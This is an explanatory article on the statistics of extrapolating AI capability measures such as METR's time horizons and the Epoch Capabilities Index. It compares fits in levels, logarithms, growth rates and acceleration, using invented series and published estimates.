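# Levels, logarithms, growth rates and acceleration in forecasts of AI capability

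## The data being extrapolated and what a usable forecast requires

Most forecasts of AI capability are extrapolations. Researchers measure how well successive AI models perform, plot the results against the models' release dates, fit a curve and read off its value at some later date. They must first choose whether to fit the measurement itself, its logarithm, its growth rate or the change in its growth rate. Economists make the same choice when modeling national output and prices. They call it the choice of *specification*, meaning which transformed variable to model and with which equation. Two specifications can fit the same few years of data about equally well and then diverge soon after the last point. Some also produce impossible values, such as a negative length of time.

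Much of this work relies on two data series. One is the *time horizon*, which METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, estimates for AI models on software tasks. The other is the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), a single ability score that the research group Epoch AI estimates for each model from its results on many benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions or tasks). Both are estimates from statistical models, so forecasts that extrapolate them start from data that already contain errors.

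### How METR estimates a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, at which the model succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where the organisation posts its estimates, explains that the horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the model can work alone, and that models typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

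Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in programming and machine learning, that take people from one second to 30 hours. One of the shortest is to identify which of four files is a shell script, and an eight-hour one is to greatly speed up a program that tests trading strategies. The team timed professionals, who had about five years' experience on average, and used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. (The geometric mean of *n* times is the *n*th root of their product, so a single very slow attempt distorts it less than it would an ordinary average.) For 21 tasks the team had no human times and estimated the length itself.

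AI agents then attempted the same tasks, about eight times each. An agent here is a model plus the software that lets it use tools. Every attempt counted as a pass or a fail; where a task gave a graded score, the team set the pass mark at human performance. This yields, for each agent, a pile of passes and fails on tasks of known length, and the researchers summarise the pile with a curve:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

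Here *p* is the probability of success, *t* is the length of the task, and the researchers estimate *h* and *β* for each agent by logistic regression, the standard method for fitting probabilities to pass-or-fail outcomes. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The value of *β* determines how steeply *p* falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose an agent has *h* = 60 minutes and *β* = 0.6, with logarithms to base 2. The curve gives it a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task, 65% for a half-hour task and 35% for a two-hour task. Its 80% horizon is the task length at which *σ* equals 0.8. This requires *β* times the bracket to equal ln 4 ≈ 1.39, so the task must be 1.39/0.6 ≈ 2.3 doublings shorter than an hour, or about 12 minutes. This fivefold gap is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50%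 horizons.

Only two numbers define each agent's curve, so the 80% horizon is not a separate measurement. In a January 2026 note on the method's limits, one of the paper's main authors at METR explained that an agent's estimated 80% horizon can fall when the agent improves on very hard tasks, because the whole curve flattens. Horizons also depend on the shape the researchers assume for the curve. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes passed every time on around a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a 50% horizon does not mean an even chance of success on every task.

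### METR's successive doubling times

A second, separate regression turns horizons into a trend. Analysts usually run it on a *frontier series*, the sequence of models that each set a new record on the measure when released. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date:

$$\log_2 h = a + b \times \text{date}$$

The slope *b* is the number of doublings per year, and 1/*b* is the doubling time. The horizon grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. It doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

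The exponential growth is an observed pattern in the estimates, not a consequence of the first regression, because release dates do not appear in the success curve. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) make this point in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical re-examination of METR's data, and do not challenge the pattern itself.

METR has since revised the tasks and the trend. The version that METR (2026) released in January under the name Time Horizon 1.1 has 228 tasks, and 31 of them take people eight hours or more, against 14 before. METR re-estimated 14 models on the new suite and compared doubling times with the old one:

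| Models released | Old suite (Time Horizon 1.0) | New suite (Time Horizon 1.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onward | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 onward | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onward | 109 days | 89 days |

The 2019 row mixes old and new estimates, because METR did not re-run the oldest models and reused its earlier estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in the new suite. In the other rows, growth looks faster on the new tasks because estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%, although the models themselves had not changed. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, but it still considers the new suite better. People had been timed on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks.

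This suite also soon became too easy, and METR has warned on its results page since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. On 20 November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and warned in its title that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update adds more open-ended work and tasks that take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, though models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding. Because the tasks changed again, part of any difference between a doubling time from the new suite and the 89 days in the table may come from the tasks rather than the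 models.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

ECI uses *item response theory*, a family of methods from educational testing. These methods take a record of which candidates got which questions right and jointly estimate each candidate's ability and each question's difficulty. They rate candidates as stronger if they pass questions that others fail, and questions as harder if only strong candidates pass them.

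METR's success curve has the same structure, with log *h* in place of ability and log *t* in place of difficulty, but METR fixes difficulty in advance by timing people. Epoch AI does not tie ability to any outside quantity. This allows it to pool many benchmarks into one index, though Nguyen and Fithian describe the resulting number as less interpretable. An ECI score has no unit like minutes, and "twice the ECI" has no clear meaning.

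For forecasting, ECI is comparable to the logarithm of the time horizon, not to the horizon in minutes. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated ability scores from METR's data, and after rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's log horizons. Extrapolating ECI linearly therefore makes the same kind of assumption as extrapolating the horizon exponentially, though researchers dispute what either scale measures.

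### Level, log level, growth rate and acceleration

All four candidates for extrapolation come from one series by repeated steps. Write $H_i$ for the *level*, the measured value at date $t_i$. The *log level* is its logarithm, here to base 2 so that one unit is one doubling. The *growth rate* is the change in the log level per unit of time, and *acceleration* is the change in the growth rate per unit of time. For measurements at equal intervals of length $\Delta$:

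$$L_i = \log_2 H_i, \qquad g_i = \frac{L_i - L_{i-1}}{\Delta}, \qquad a_i = \frac{g_i - g_{i-1}}{\Delta}$$

AI models are released at uneven intervals, so calculating the growth rate between two releases means dividing by the actual time between them. Acceleration is the change in growth rate from one gap to the next, divided by the time between the midpoints of those gaps.

In this invented example of the steps, five frontier models appear six months apart, with time horizons of 15, 30, 64, 148 and 364 minutes. The table measures log level relative to the first model, which only shifts every value by the same amount.

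| Years since first model | Level (minutes) | Log level (doublings) | Growth rate (doublings per year) | Acceleration (doublings per year, per year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 0 | | |
| 0.5 | 30 | 1.0 | 2.0 | |
| 1.0 | 64 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| 1.5 | 148 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| 2.0 | 364 | 4.6 | 2.6 | 0.4 |

Each round of differencing leaves one fewer data point, so five levels give four growth rates and three accelerations. The doubling time is the inverse of the growth rate, and it shortens from 6 months to about 4.6. Growth like this, with a rising rate, is *superexponential*, which means the curve bends upward even on a logarithmic vertical axis.

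"Acceleration" is ambiguous unless the scale is clear. The level in this series rises by 15 minutes, then 34, then 84, then 216, which looks like acceleration on a linear plot. But a series that doubled exactly every six months would also gain more minutes each time, even though its growth rate stayed constant. Below, "acceleration" means a change in the growth rate unless the text names another scale.

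A forecaster can assume that any column of the table follows a simple pattern and convert the result to minutes. Adding up the assumed accelerations gives future growth rates, adding up the growth rates gives the log level, and multiplying 15 by 2 raised to the log level gives the horizon. Each specification is used to forecast the horizon at year 4, two years after the last data point. The series has negligible noise, so any disagreement among the forecasts comes from the specifications.

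### Five tests of a forecast

A close fit to past data is only weak evidence for a specification, since several will usually fit closely. A usable forecast should also predict only possible values, have stable fitted parameters, not be determined by any single data point, give intervals that reflect the real uncertainty, and predict later data well.

The possible values depend on the measure. A time horizon is longer than zero, a benchmark score lies between 0 and 100%, and a frontier series cannot fall, because it includes only new records. Whether a time horizon can be infinite is less clear. The METR author who wrote the January note thinks there is a good argument that artificial general intelligence, AI able to do whatever people can, would have an infinite time horizon. An infinite value in a forecast therefore needs to be justified, especially when the equation gives a date for it.

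Stability means that the fitted numbers are similar whichever stretch of data the forecaster uses. A model that assumes a constant doubling time should therefore give roughly the same doubling time for each period. METR's record does poorly on this test. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimates the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Kwa and colleagues had earlier estimated 143 days from the 2024 models. The doubling time seems to have shortened, but estimates from short windows also differ between careful analysts, even for the same year.

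In the invented series, a single point affects some specifications much more than others. Suppose the last horizon was really 243 minutes, so the reported 364 was 50% too high. An error of that size is ordinary; the METR note puts the historical error bars at about a factor of two in each direction. Correcting it lowers the last growth rate from 2.6 doublings a year to 1.4, which changes apparent steady acceleration into a sharp slowdown. The slope of a straight line through all five log levels falls only from 2.3 to about 2.1.

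Errors that all the models share do less harm to a trend. Multiplying every horizon by 2.3 raises each log level by 1.2 doublings but leaves growth rates and accelerations unchanged. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes the trend, treating the human task times as uncertain. It found that a systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, largely because a shared error does not affect growth rates. The reanalysis could not test one bias without more data from METR. If stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks, the error would grow with task length and could change the doubling time.

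A forecast interval has to cover measurement error, uncertainty about the fitted parameters and uncertainty about the specification. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the record time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and by early March Cotra thought the forecast much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR's 95% interval for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Assuming a normal distribution on the log scale, the corresponding 60% interval would span a factor of about three. Cotra's 60% range spans a factor of 2.7, so as a forecast of what METR would measure, it left almost no room for uncertainty about the trend itself.

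The last test, success on later data, is the hardest to pass with a poor model. In a *held-out test*, the forecaster fits a model to the earlier part of a series and scores its predictions of the later part. The later measurements must use the same benchmark, or someone must have re-run the old AI models on the new one. Otherwise, GPT-5's 55% jump between METR's two suites would look like a forecasting error. The benchmark must also be reliable at the predicted value. Cotra's median forecast of 24 hours was beyond the 16 hours at which METR stopped trusting its tasks, so the suite for which she made the forecast could not have confirmed it, even if it was correct.

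## Straight lines in levels and in logarithms

The simplest way to extend a series is to draw a straight line through it. A forecaster who does so must choose between the levels and the log levels:

$$H(t) = a + b\,t \qquad\text{or}\qquad \log_2 H(t) = c + g\,t$$

Here *t* is the date in years. On the level line, the time horizon gains the same number of minutes, *b*, every year. On the log line, it gains the same number of doublings, *g*, every year, so it is multiplied by 2<sup>*g*</sup> each year, which is exponential growth.

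A forecaster who extends a straight line in levels assumes that the growth rate will fall, because a constant addition is a shrinking share of a growing total. A time horizon of 60 minutes that gains 60 minutes a year takes one year to double, two years to double again and four years to double a third time. On a straight line in logarithms, every doubling takes the same amount of time.

### Both lines on the invented series

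The usual fitting method is *least squares*, which picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical gaps between the line and the data. For the five invented horizons it gives

$$H = -39 + 163.2\,t \qquad\text{and}\qquad \log_2(H/15) = -0.10 + 2.30\,t$$

The level line adds 163.2 minutes a year, or 81.6 every six months. The log line doubles about every 5.2 months.

| Years since first model | Measured (minutes) | Level line (minutes) | Log line (minutes) |
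|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | −39 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 43 | 31 |
| 1.0 | 64 | 124 | 69 |
| 1.5 | 148 | 206 | 153 |
| 2.0 | 364 | 287 | 339 |
| 4.0 (forecast) | | 614 (about 10 hours) | about 8,240 (137 hours) |

The straight line in levels starts at −39 minutes, which is impossible. It ends at 287 minutes, although the latest model had already reached 364, so its forecast starts well below the data. On this line, the horizon would take another 3.8 years to double from year 4.

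At year 4, the usual formulas for a 95% forecast interval give 1.8 to 19 hours for the level line and 81 to 234 hours for the log line. These intervals do not overlap. Each allows for noise and for uncertainty about the slope, but not for the possibility that its line has the wrong shape.

The log line cannot give a negative horizon, because 2 raised to any power is positive. As the line is extended backward, the horizon shrinks toward zero but never reaches it. For a quantity that is falling, such as the cost of a task, the same difference appears when the lines are extended forward. The level line reaches zero on some date and then goes negative, while the log line gives a cost that keeps halving.

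A log plot cannot show a model that fails everything, because zero has no logarithm. METR ran into a version of this problem when AI models from before 2023 scored zero, or almost zero, on its original tasks, the shortest of which took people a minute. Kwa and colleagues therefore wrote 66 tasks that take people between one and 30 seconds, which allowed them to estimate horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

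### How the error scale weights the data

A least-squares fit to levels measures errors in minutes, while a fit to logarithms measures them in doublings, so the choice of scale determines which data points have the most influence.

Correcting the 50% error in the last invented horizon cuts the slope of the level line from 163 to 115 minutes a year. If the first horizon was 50% too high instead, its true value was 10 minutes, and correcting it raises the slope only to 165. The same proportional error changes this slope 24 times as much at the end of the series as at the start, because the last horizon, 364 minutes, is 24 times the first, 15 minutes. On the log scale, the slope falls by 0.23 doublings a year if the last horizon is corrected and rises by the same amount if the first is.

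Taking logs stops the largest values from dominating the fit, but the log forecast is still sensitive to errors in single points because extrapolation compounds any error in the slope. Correcting the last point lowers the level line's forecast for year 4 from 10.2 to 7.4 hours and the log line's from 137 to 78 hours, a larger cut even in percentage terms. Correcting the first point adds five minutes to the level line's forecast but raises the log line's from 137 to 206 hours.

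Logarithms also make the smallest values matter. GPT-2 and o3, at the two ends of METR's original trend, are about 11.7 doublings and 2,253 days apart, so a straight line through only those two models on a log plot gives a doubling time of 193 days. If GPT-2's time horizon were 4 seconds instead of 2, the doubling time would be 211 days. The difference between 2 and 4 seconds would be invisible on a linear plot in minutes.

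Which weighting is better depends on the errors, because ordinary least squares works best when their spread is about the same at every date. METR's error bars usually extend a factor of two in each direction, which means 7.5 to 30 minutes for a 15-minute horizon and 182 to 728 minutes for a 364-minute one. The later error bar is about 24 times as wide in minutes, but both extend one doubling either way, so taking logs makes the variance steady.

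Taking logs does not always make the errors similar in size. METR's error bars have grown, even on the log scale, as its tasks have become too easy for newer models. One remedy is *weighted* least squares, which gives less influence to noisier points. Kwa and colleagues tried it on their log trend and found it made little difference.

The error scale is a separate choice from the shape of the curve. A forecaster can fit an exponential to the invented series by minimizing squared errors measured in minutes instead of in logs. The curve then closely follows the last two points, where growth was fastest, and doubles every 4.8 months. Its forecast for year 4 is about 199 hours, against 137 for the log line, although both are two-parameter exponentials fitted to the same five points.

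The choice between levels and logarithms matters in a published dispute over METR's trend. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's horizons for 15 record-setting models by minimizing the mean squared error in the horizon itself. Their curve had an error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. But METR had fitted its exponential to the logs of the horizons, which put it at a disadvantage when scored on raw horizons, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two are not directly comparable. The early models also barely affect the score. A curve that put GPT-2 at one minute instead of two seconds would be wrong by a factor of 30, yet would add less than one squared minute to the total. The comparison therefore mainly tests how well each curve fits the 2025 models, which is weak evidence about the shape of the whole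 trend.

### Converting a log forecast back to minutes

A line fitted to base-2 logs estimates the average log horizon at each date. Raising 2 to that power gives the median horizon, assuming the errors are symmetric on the log scale. The mean horizon is higher because a doubling adds more hours than a halving removes. For example, if the forecast for year 4 is 137 hours and the true value is equally likely to be double that (275 hours) or half (69 hours), the mean is 172 hours.

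If the errors on the log scale follow a normal distribution, the correction is

$$\text{mean} = \text{median} \times e^{s^2/2}$$

where *s* is the standard deviation of the forecast error in natural logarithms. One doubling is 0.693 in those units. The table applies the formula to the 137-hour forecast, for three assumed sizes of error.

| Standard deviation of the error | Median | Mean | 95% interval |
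|---|---|---|---|
| Half a doubling | 137 hours | 146 hours | 70 to 271 hours |
| One doubling | 137 hours | 175 hours | 35 to 535 hours |
| Two doublings | 137 hours | 359 hours | 9 to 2,080 hours |

Each of the three intervals extends the same number of doublings above and below its median, but more hours above than below. In the middle row, the lower limit is about 100 hours below the median and the upper limit is about 400 hours above it.

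Whether the median or the mean is the better summary depends on its use. The horizon is equally likely to be above or below the median, which is what most people reading a trend line want. The mean is the right number for expected totals or averages, such as the average cost over many similar projects. Forecasters should say which one they are reporting, because the two differ by a factor of 2.6 when the uncertainty is two doublings.

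The mean is also sensitive to uncertainty in *s*. With five data points the forecaster has to estimate *s* as well, and allowing for that replaces the normal distribution with Student's *t* distribution, which has fatter tails. When the forecast is converted out of logs, the *t* distribution gives an infinite mean but leaves the median unaffected. This is a good reason to report medians for short series.

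Real intervals can be asymmetric even in logs. In its January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper limit is 15.6 hours (2.1 doublings) above the estimate, and the lower limit is 3 hours (1.4 doublings) below it. Taking logs removes most, but not all, of the asymmetry, so a normal distribution on the log scale would understate how long the horizon might be.

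### METR's comparison of fitted curves

Kwa and colleagues justify their choice of an exponential in an appendix. They report that it fits the log horizons with an R² of at least 0.96, whichever version of the data and method they use. (R² is the share of the variation in the data that the curve accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit.) They say that a straight line in levels and a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a definite date, fit poorly, but they show only a plot for these two and give no R².

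They considered more flexible curves and decided against them. One was a double exponential, in which the growth rate can grow. It includes the ordinary exponential as a special case, so it will always fit at least as well. Another was an S-shaped curve. Its early part looks like an exponential, so data with no sign of leveling off cannot show when the curve will level off. With only 12 frontier models to fit, they thought extra parameters would be more likely to overfit than to improve the forecast.

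GPT-4's horizon is much closer to a straight line in logarithms than to a straight line in minutes. A straight line in minutes from GPT-2 in February 2019 to o3 in April 2025 gives a horizon of 73 minutes in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. A straight line in logarithms between the same two models gives 7 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian put GPT-4's horizon at about 4 minutes, so the log line is too high by less than a factor of two and the level line by a factor of 18.

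The R² of 0.96 is less informative than it looks. An R² on the log scale measures variation in doublings and an R² on levels measures variation in minutes, so comparing the two is not a sound way to rank curves. On the invented series, the log line scores 0.997 and the level line 0.81, each on its own scale. When both are measured in minutes, the squared errors add up to 653 for the log line and 15,907 for the level line, so the log line still fits much better. Econometricians have formal tests for choosing between logs and levels, which matter more when the results are closer.

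A straight line can also have a high R² simply because the data cover a huge range. If METR's 12 models were spread evenly over 11.7 doublings, typical errors of half a doubling, or about 40%, would still leave an R² of about 0.98. Errors that large could easily hide a bend. The invented series has an R² of 0.997 on the log scale even though its growth rate rises from 2.0 to 2.6 doublings a year. The bend is visible in the errors, since the data lie above the log line at both ends and below it in the middle.

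*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of METR's newer data, found that four trend shapes fitted equally well, including a straight line and a quadratic curve in the log horizon. For the date when the horizon reaches 125 years, the straight line gave a 95% interval of June 2031 to October 2033, while the quadratic gave July 2028 to March 2032. So METR's data rule out constant additions to the horizon, but they do not establish a constant growth rate.

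A straight line on a log plot of time horizons also doesn't imply that the difficulty of the tasks AI can do is rising steadily. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard METR's tasks are for AI as a function of how long they take people, and found that difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look equal on a log plot.

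### A series that grew by constant additions

A straight line in logarithms may have been the wrong default for *total factor productivity* (TFP) for decades. TFP is the part of economic output that the quantities of labor and capital do not explain, and economists often use it as a rough measure of technology. Growth models since the 1950s have assumed that TFP grows exponentially. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) argues that it grows by constant additions.

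Philippon fitted an additive and an exponential model to US productivity from 1947 to 1983 and used both to predict 1984 to 2019. The exponential model predicted far too much growth, while the additive one stayed close to the data. With productivity set to 1 in 1947, it rose by about 0.025 a year. That was 2.5% growth at first, about 1.25% after 40 years, when productivity had doubled, and around 1% after 60 years. Philippon argues that economists were long puzzled by the US productivity slowdown largely because they expected a constant percentage growth rate.

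A more careful version made a new forecast every year from a running average of past additions or past growth rates, and scored the forecasts on both scales. These are the typical errors (root mean squared errors) for the postwar United States:

| Scored in | Years ahead | Additive model | Exponential model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | 10 | 0.047 | 0.064 |
| Levels | 20 | 0.069 | 0.112 |
| Logs | 10 | 0.045 | 0.059 |
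| Logs | 20 | 0.063 | 0.100 |

The additive model performs better whether it is scored in levels or in logarithms. Converting from logs back to levels makes no practical difference here. Philippon calculates that the correction to the mean is about 0.11% over ten years, against expected growth of 13.6%. US productivity is much less volatile than AI time horizons, so its median and mean are almost equal.

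Chance could produce the same result, so Philippon simulated 5,000 histories of 73 years in which growth was exponential. The additive model still did better in about a quarter of them. But its advantage was as large as in the real data, about 0.015 at ten years, in only 2% of the simulations, or 4% of those in which growth happened to slow down.

The additive model also forecast better in all 23 countries with long records, where the exponential model's ten-year errors were 30% to 60% larger. But the additive model's slope has to change occasionally. Philippon joins British data before 1930 to American data after it and finds breaks around 1650, 1830 and 1930, with the yearly addition rising about ninefold in 1930. A straight line in levels forecasts well between breaks, but one fitted to data before 1930 would not have predicted the larger additions that followed.

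Critics of the first version objected that the additive model's advantage might come from the noise rather than the trend. In levels, the standard deviation of yearly changes in US productivity has stayed about the same since 1890, at 0.13 before the Second World War and 0.11 after 1947. In percentage terms, the changes have become much steadier. An exponential model with constant percentage noise therefore misrepresents the noise, and will score worse in a statistical comparison for that reason even if its trend is right. The variance is steadier here in levels, whereas in METR's case it is steadier in logarithms.

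Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, addressed this objection by letting the size of the noise change at three dates in both models. The additive model still received nearly all of the statistical weight. They also compared the models' point forecasts, ignoring the spread around them. With productivity set to 1 in 1890, the typical ten-year error was 0.26 for the additive model and 0.40 for the exponential. Giving the exponential model two changes of growth rate did not help it, even when the additive model had only one change of slope. These checks answer most of the objection for the United States.

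The evidence from outside the United States is a little less clear. In the table of forecast errors by country, the additive model does better in 22 of 23 countries. The exception is Greece in the table but Ireland in the text. China's record is ambiguous because its productivity took off around 1980 after a long stagnation. In the National Bureau of Economic Research version, Jones and colleagues describe US growth more cautiously as "conditionally additive" and call the international data consistent with that.

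The dispute lasted so long because the two lines take a long time to separate when growth is slow. In Philippon's rough calculation, a quantity that starts at 1 and grows at rate *g* for *t* years reaches *e*<sup>*gt*</sup> on the exponential path and 1 + *gt* on the additive one, a gap of about (*gt*)²/2 when *gt* is small. If growth is 2% a year and the noise has a standard deviation of 1%, the gap takes about ten years to exceed two standard deviations, even with a known trend and no breaks. Jones and colleagues find that the US data were inconclusive until about 1960, partly because growth was slow before the First World War and partly because the break in the 1930s looked like the upward curve of an exponential.

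Time horizons grow much faster, so exponential and linear paths can be told apart quickly. At METR's original doubling time of 207 days, *g* is 1.22 a year, and error bars of a factor of two correspond to a standard deviation of about 0.35 in natural logs. The gap between the logs of the two paths is *gt* − ln(1 + *gt*), which passes two standard deviations after about 17 months, well within the six years that METR's original record covers. With equally noisy estimates, a measure that rose only 20% a year would need more than eight years to reach the same gap.

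## Forecasting from growth rates

Instead of fitting a line to the log levels, a forecaster can extrapolate the growth rates, which come from *differencing* the log levels (subtracting each from the next) and are 2.0, 2.2, 2.4 and 2.6 doublings a year in the invented series. The forecaster then picks a rate *g* and adds it to the last measured log level, $L_n$, for each of the *k* years ahead:

$$L(t_n + k) = L_n + g\,k$$

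The obvious candidates for *g* are the average of the past rates (2.3) and the latest rate (2.6). The table compares both with the fitted log line. Its final column repeats the forecasts with the last horizon corrected from 364 to 243 minutes.

| Method | Starting value at year 2 | Doublings a year | Forecast for year 4 | Forecast with last horizon corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted log line | 339 minutes | 2.3 | 137 hours | 78 hours |
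| Average growth rate | 364 minutes | 2.3 | 147 hours | 66 hours |
| Latest growth rate | 364 minutes | 2.6 | 223 hours | 30 hours |

### Starting from the last point

The fitted line and the average rate happen to have the same slope here. But the line passes below the last model, at 339 minutes, while the growth-rate forecast starts from the measured 364 minutes, so the growth-rate forecast is 7% higher at every future date.

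Which starting point is better depends on why the last model is above the line. If the cause is measurement error, the next models will probably fall back toward the line. If the last model made a real gain that later models will build on, the forecast should start from that model. Econometricians call a series in which such gains persist a random walk with drift, and its forecast errors grow as the forecast extends further ahead.

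The choice of starting model can change a forecast by much more than 7%. On METR's current suite, o3 has a horizon of 121 minutes. At the long-run doubling time of 196 days, that would have grown to about 5.7 hours by February 2026, when METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours. Starting from Opus 4.6 instead of o3 therefore roughly doubles every later forecast. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 is too wide for us to tell whether the model was really above the old trend.

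### Only two observations set the average

The textbook section *Some simple forecasting methods* calls extrapolation at the average past change the *drift method*, and points out that it amounts to drawing a line through the first and last observations. The reason is that each log level in between enters the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

$$\bar g = \frac{(L_2 - L_1) + (L_3 - L_2) + \dots + (L_n - L_{n-1})}{t_n - t_1} = \frac{L_n - L_1}{t_n - t_1}$$

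If the three middle horizons in the invented series had been 20, 25 and 40 minutes instead of 30, 64 and 148, the average growth rate would still be 2.3 doublings a year and its forecast still 147 hours. The slope of the fitted log line would fall to about 2.0 doublings a year, and its forecast would drop from 137 hours to 47. The average growth rate depends only on the first and last horizons, even though its calculation appears to use all of them.

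Revising two estimates can also change the measured pace of a whole period. When METR moved to its new suite in January 2026, its estimate for the first version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes and its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes. The models are about 29 months apart, so the revision shortened the average doubling time between them from 188 days to 148.

Errors in the first and last measurements affect the estimated growth rate less when the measurements are far apart in time. METR, for example, considers the long-run trend much the same whether GPT-2's time horizon was half a second or three seconds.

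### How differencing magnifies noise

Each measured log level is the true value plus an error. Write the errors as $e_i$ and suppose that they are independent, with variance $s^2$. A growth rate depends on the difference between two log levels, so it contains two errors:

$$\text{Var}(e_i - e_{i-1}) = s^2 + s^2 = 2s^2$$

Acceleration depends on the difference between two successive differences, in which the middle error counts twice. Doubling an error quadruples its variance:

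$$\text{Var}(e_i - 2e_{i-1} + e_{i-2}) = s^2 + 4s^2 + s^2 = 6s^2$$

METR's 95% error bars usually extend one doubling either way, so *s* is about 0.5 doublings. The typical error is then about 0.7 doublings in a difference and 1.25 in a difference of differences.

In the invented series, the true gain every six months is between 1.0 and 1.3 doublings, so an error of 0.7 is large but doesn't completely hide the growth. The true change from one gain to the next is only 0.1, and the error in that change is more than 12 times as large. With noise like METR's, nobody could detect the series' steady acceleration by comparing successive growth rates.

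Errors also make successive growth rates move in opposite directions. If METR overestimates one model's horizon, growth looks too fast up to that model and too slow after it. Someone watching the rates one at a time would see a false speed-up followed by a false slowdown.

Assuming that the models' errors are independent is too pessimistic, because the errors are partly shared and shared errors cancel in a difference. But even if nine tenths of the error variance were common to all models, the remaining error in the acceleration would be about 0.4 doublings, four times the true value. Fitting one smooth curve to all the points reduces the error more. For the invented series, a quadratic fitted to the five log levels would estimate the true acceleration of 0.1 with an error of about 0.27, and getting the error below 0.05 would take ten models at six-month intervals.

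Growth rates also become more accurate as the time between the two measurements increases, because the same error in doublings is divided by more years:

| Time between the two models | Typical error in the growth rate (doublings a year) |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 8.7 |
| 6 months | 1.4 |
| 2 years | 0.36 |
| 6 years | 0.12 |

The long-run growth rate in METR's data is about 1.9 doublings a year. An average rate is quite precise over six years but almost pure noise over one month. However, a long window averages over any change in pace within it.

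Growth rates measured over short periods are fragile, as two of Anthropic's models illustrate. According to Cotra, Claude Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and the estimated horizon rose from about 5 hours to about 12, a rate of six doublings a year. In a March 2026 note on its modeling choices, METR (2026) recalculated the horizons without the roughly 15% of tasks whose text and solutions are public. Most models' horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but that of Opus 4.6 fell from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because it had done very well on a handful of machine-learning tasks. Using that figure and leaving Opus 4.5 at 5 hours gives a rate of 2.5 doublings a year. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores were legitimate, so neither rate is obviously the right one.

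Errors that affect only the newest models bias the growth rate. Until March 2026, a mistake in METR's fitting code inflated recent models' horizons. Correcting it cut some of them by 20% and had smaller effects on older models. In the same note, METR says it suspects another bias of this kind. The lengths of the longest tasks in the suite are probably overestimated, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by around 30%, though METR cannot rule out anything from 0 to 60%. A 30% cut is about half a doubling. If it applied only to the last model in a one-year window, a doubling time of 89 days would become about 102.

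### Uneven gaps and record-setting models

AI companies release models at irregular intervals, so the gap between two records can be a few weeks or most of a year. *WeirdML Time Horizons* estimates horizons for record-setting models on WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark, using a language model's predictions of how long the tasks would take people. The growth rates in this table come from its horizons and release months.

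| From | To | Gap (months) | Horizon (hours) | Doublings a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | o4-mini | 7 | 6.2 to 8.4 | 0.8 |
| o4-mini | o3-pro | 2 | 8.4 to 11.8 | 2.9 |
| o3-pro | GPT-5 | 2 | 11.8 to 14.5 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | 3 | 14.5 to 22.3 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | 1 | 22.3 to 30.6 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | 30.6 to 37.7 | 1.8 |

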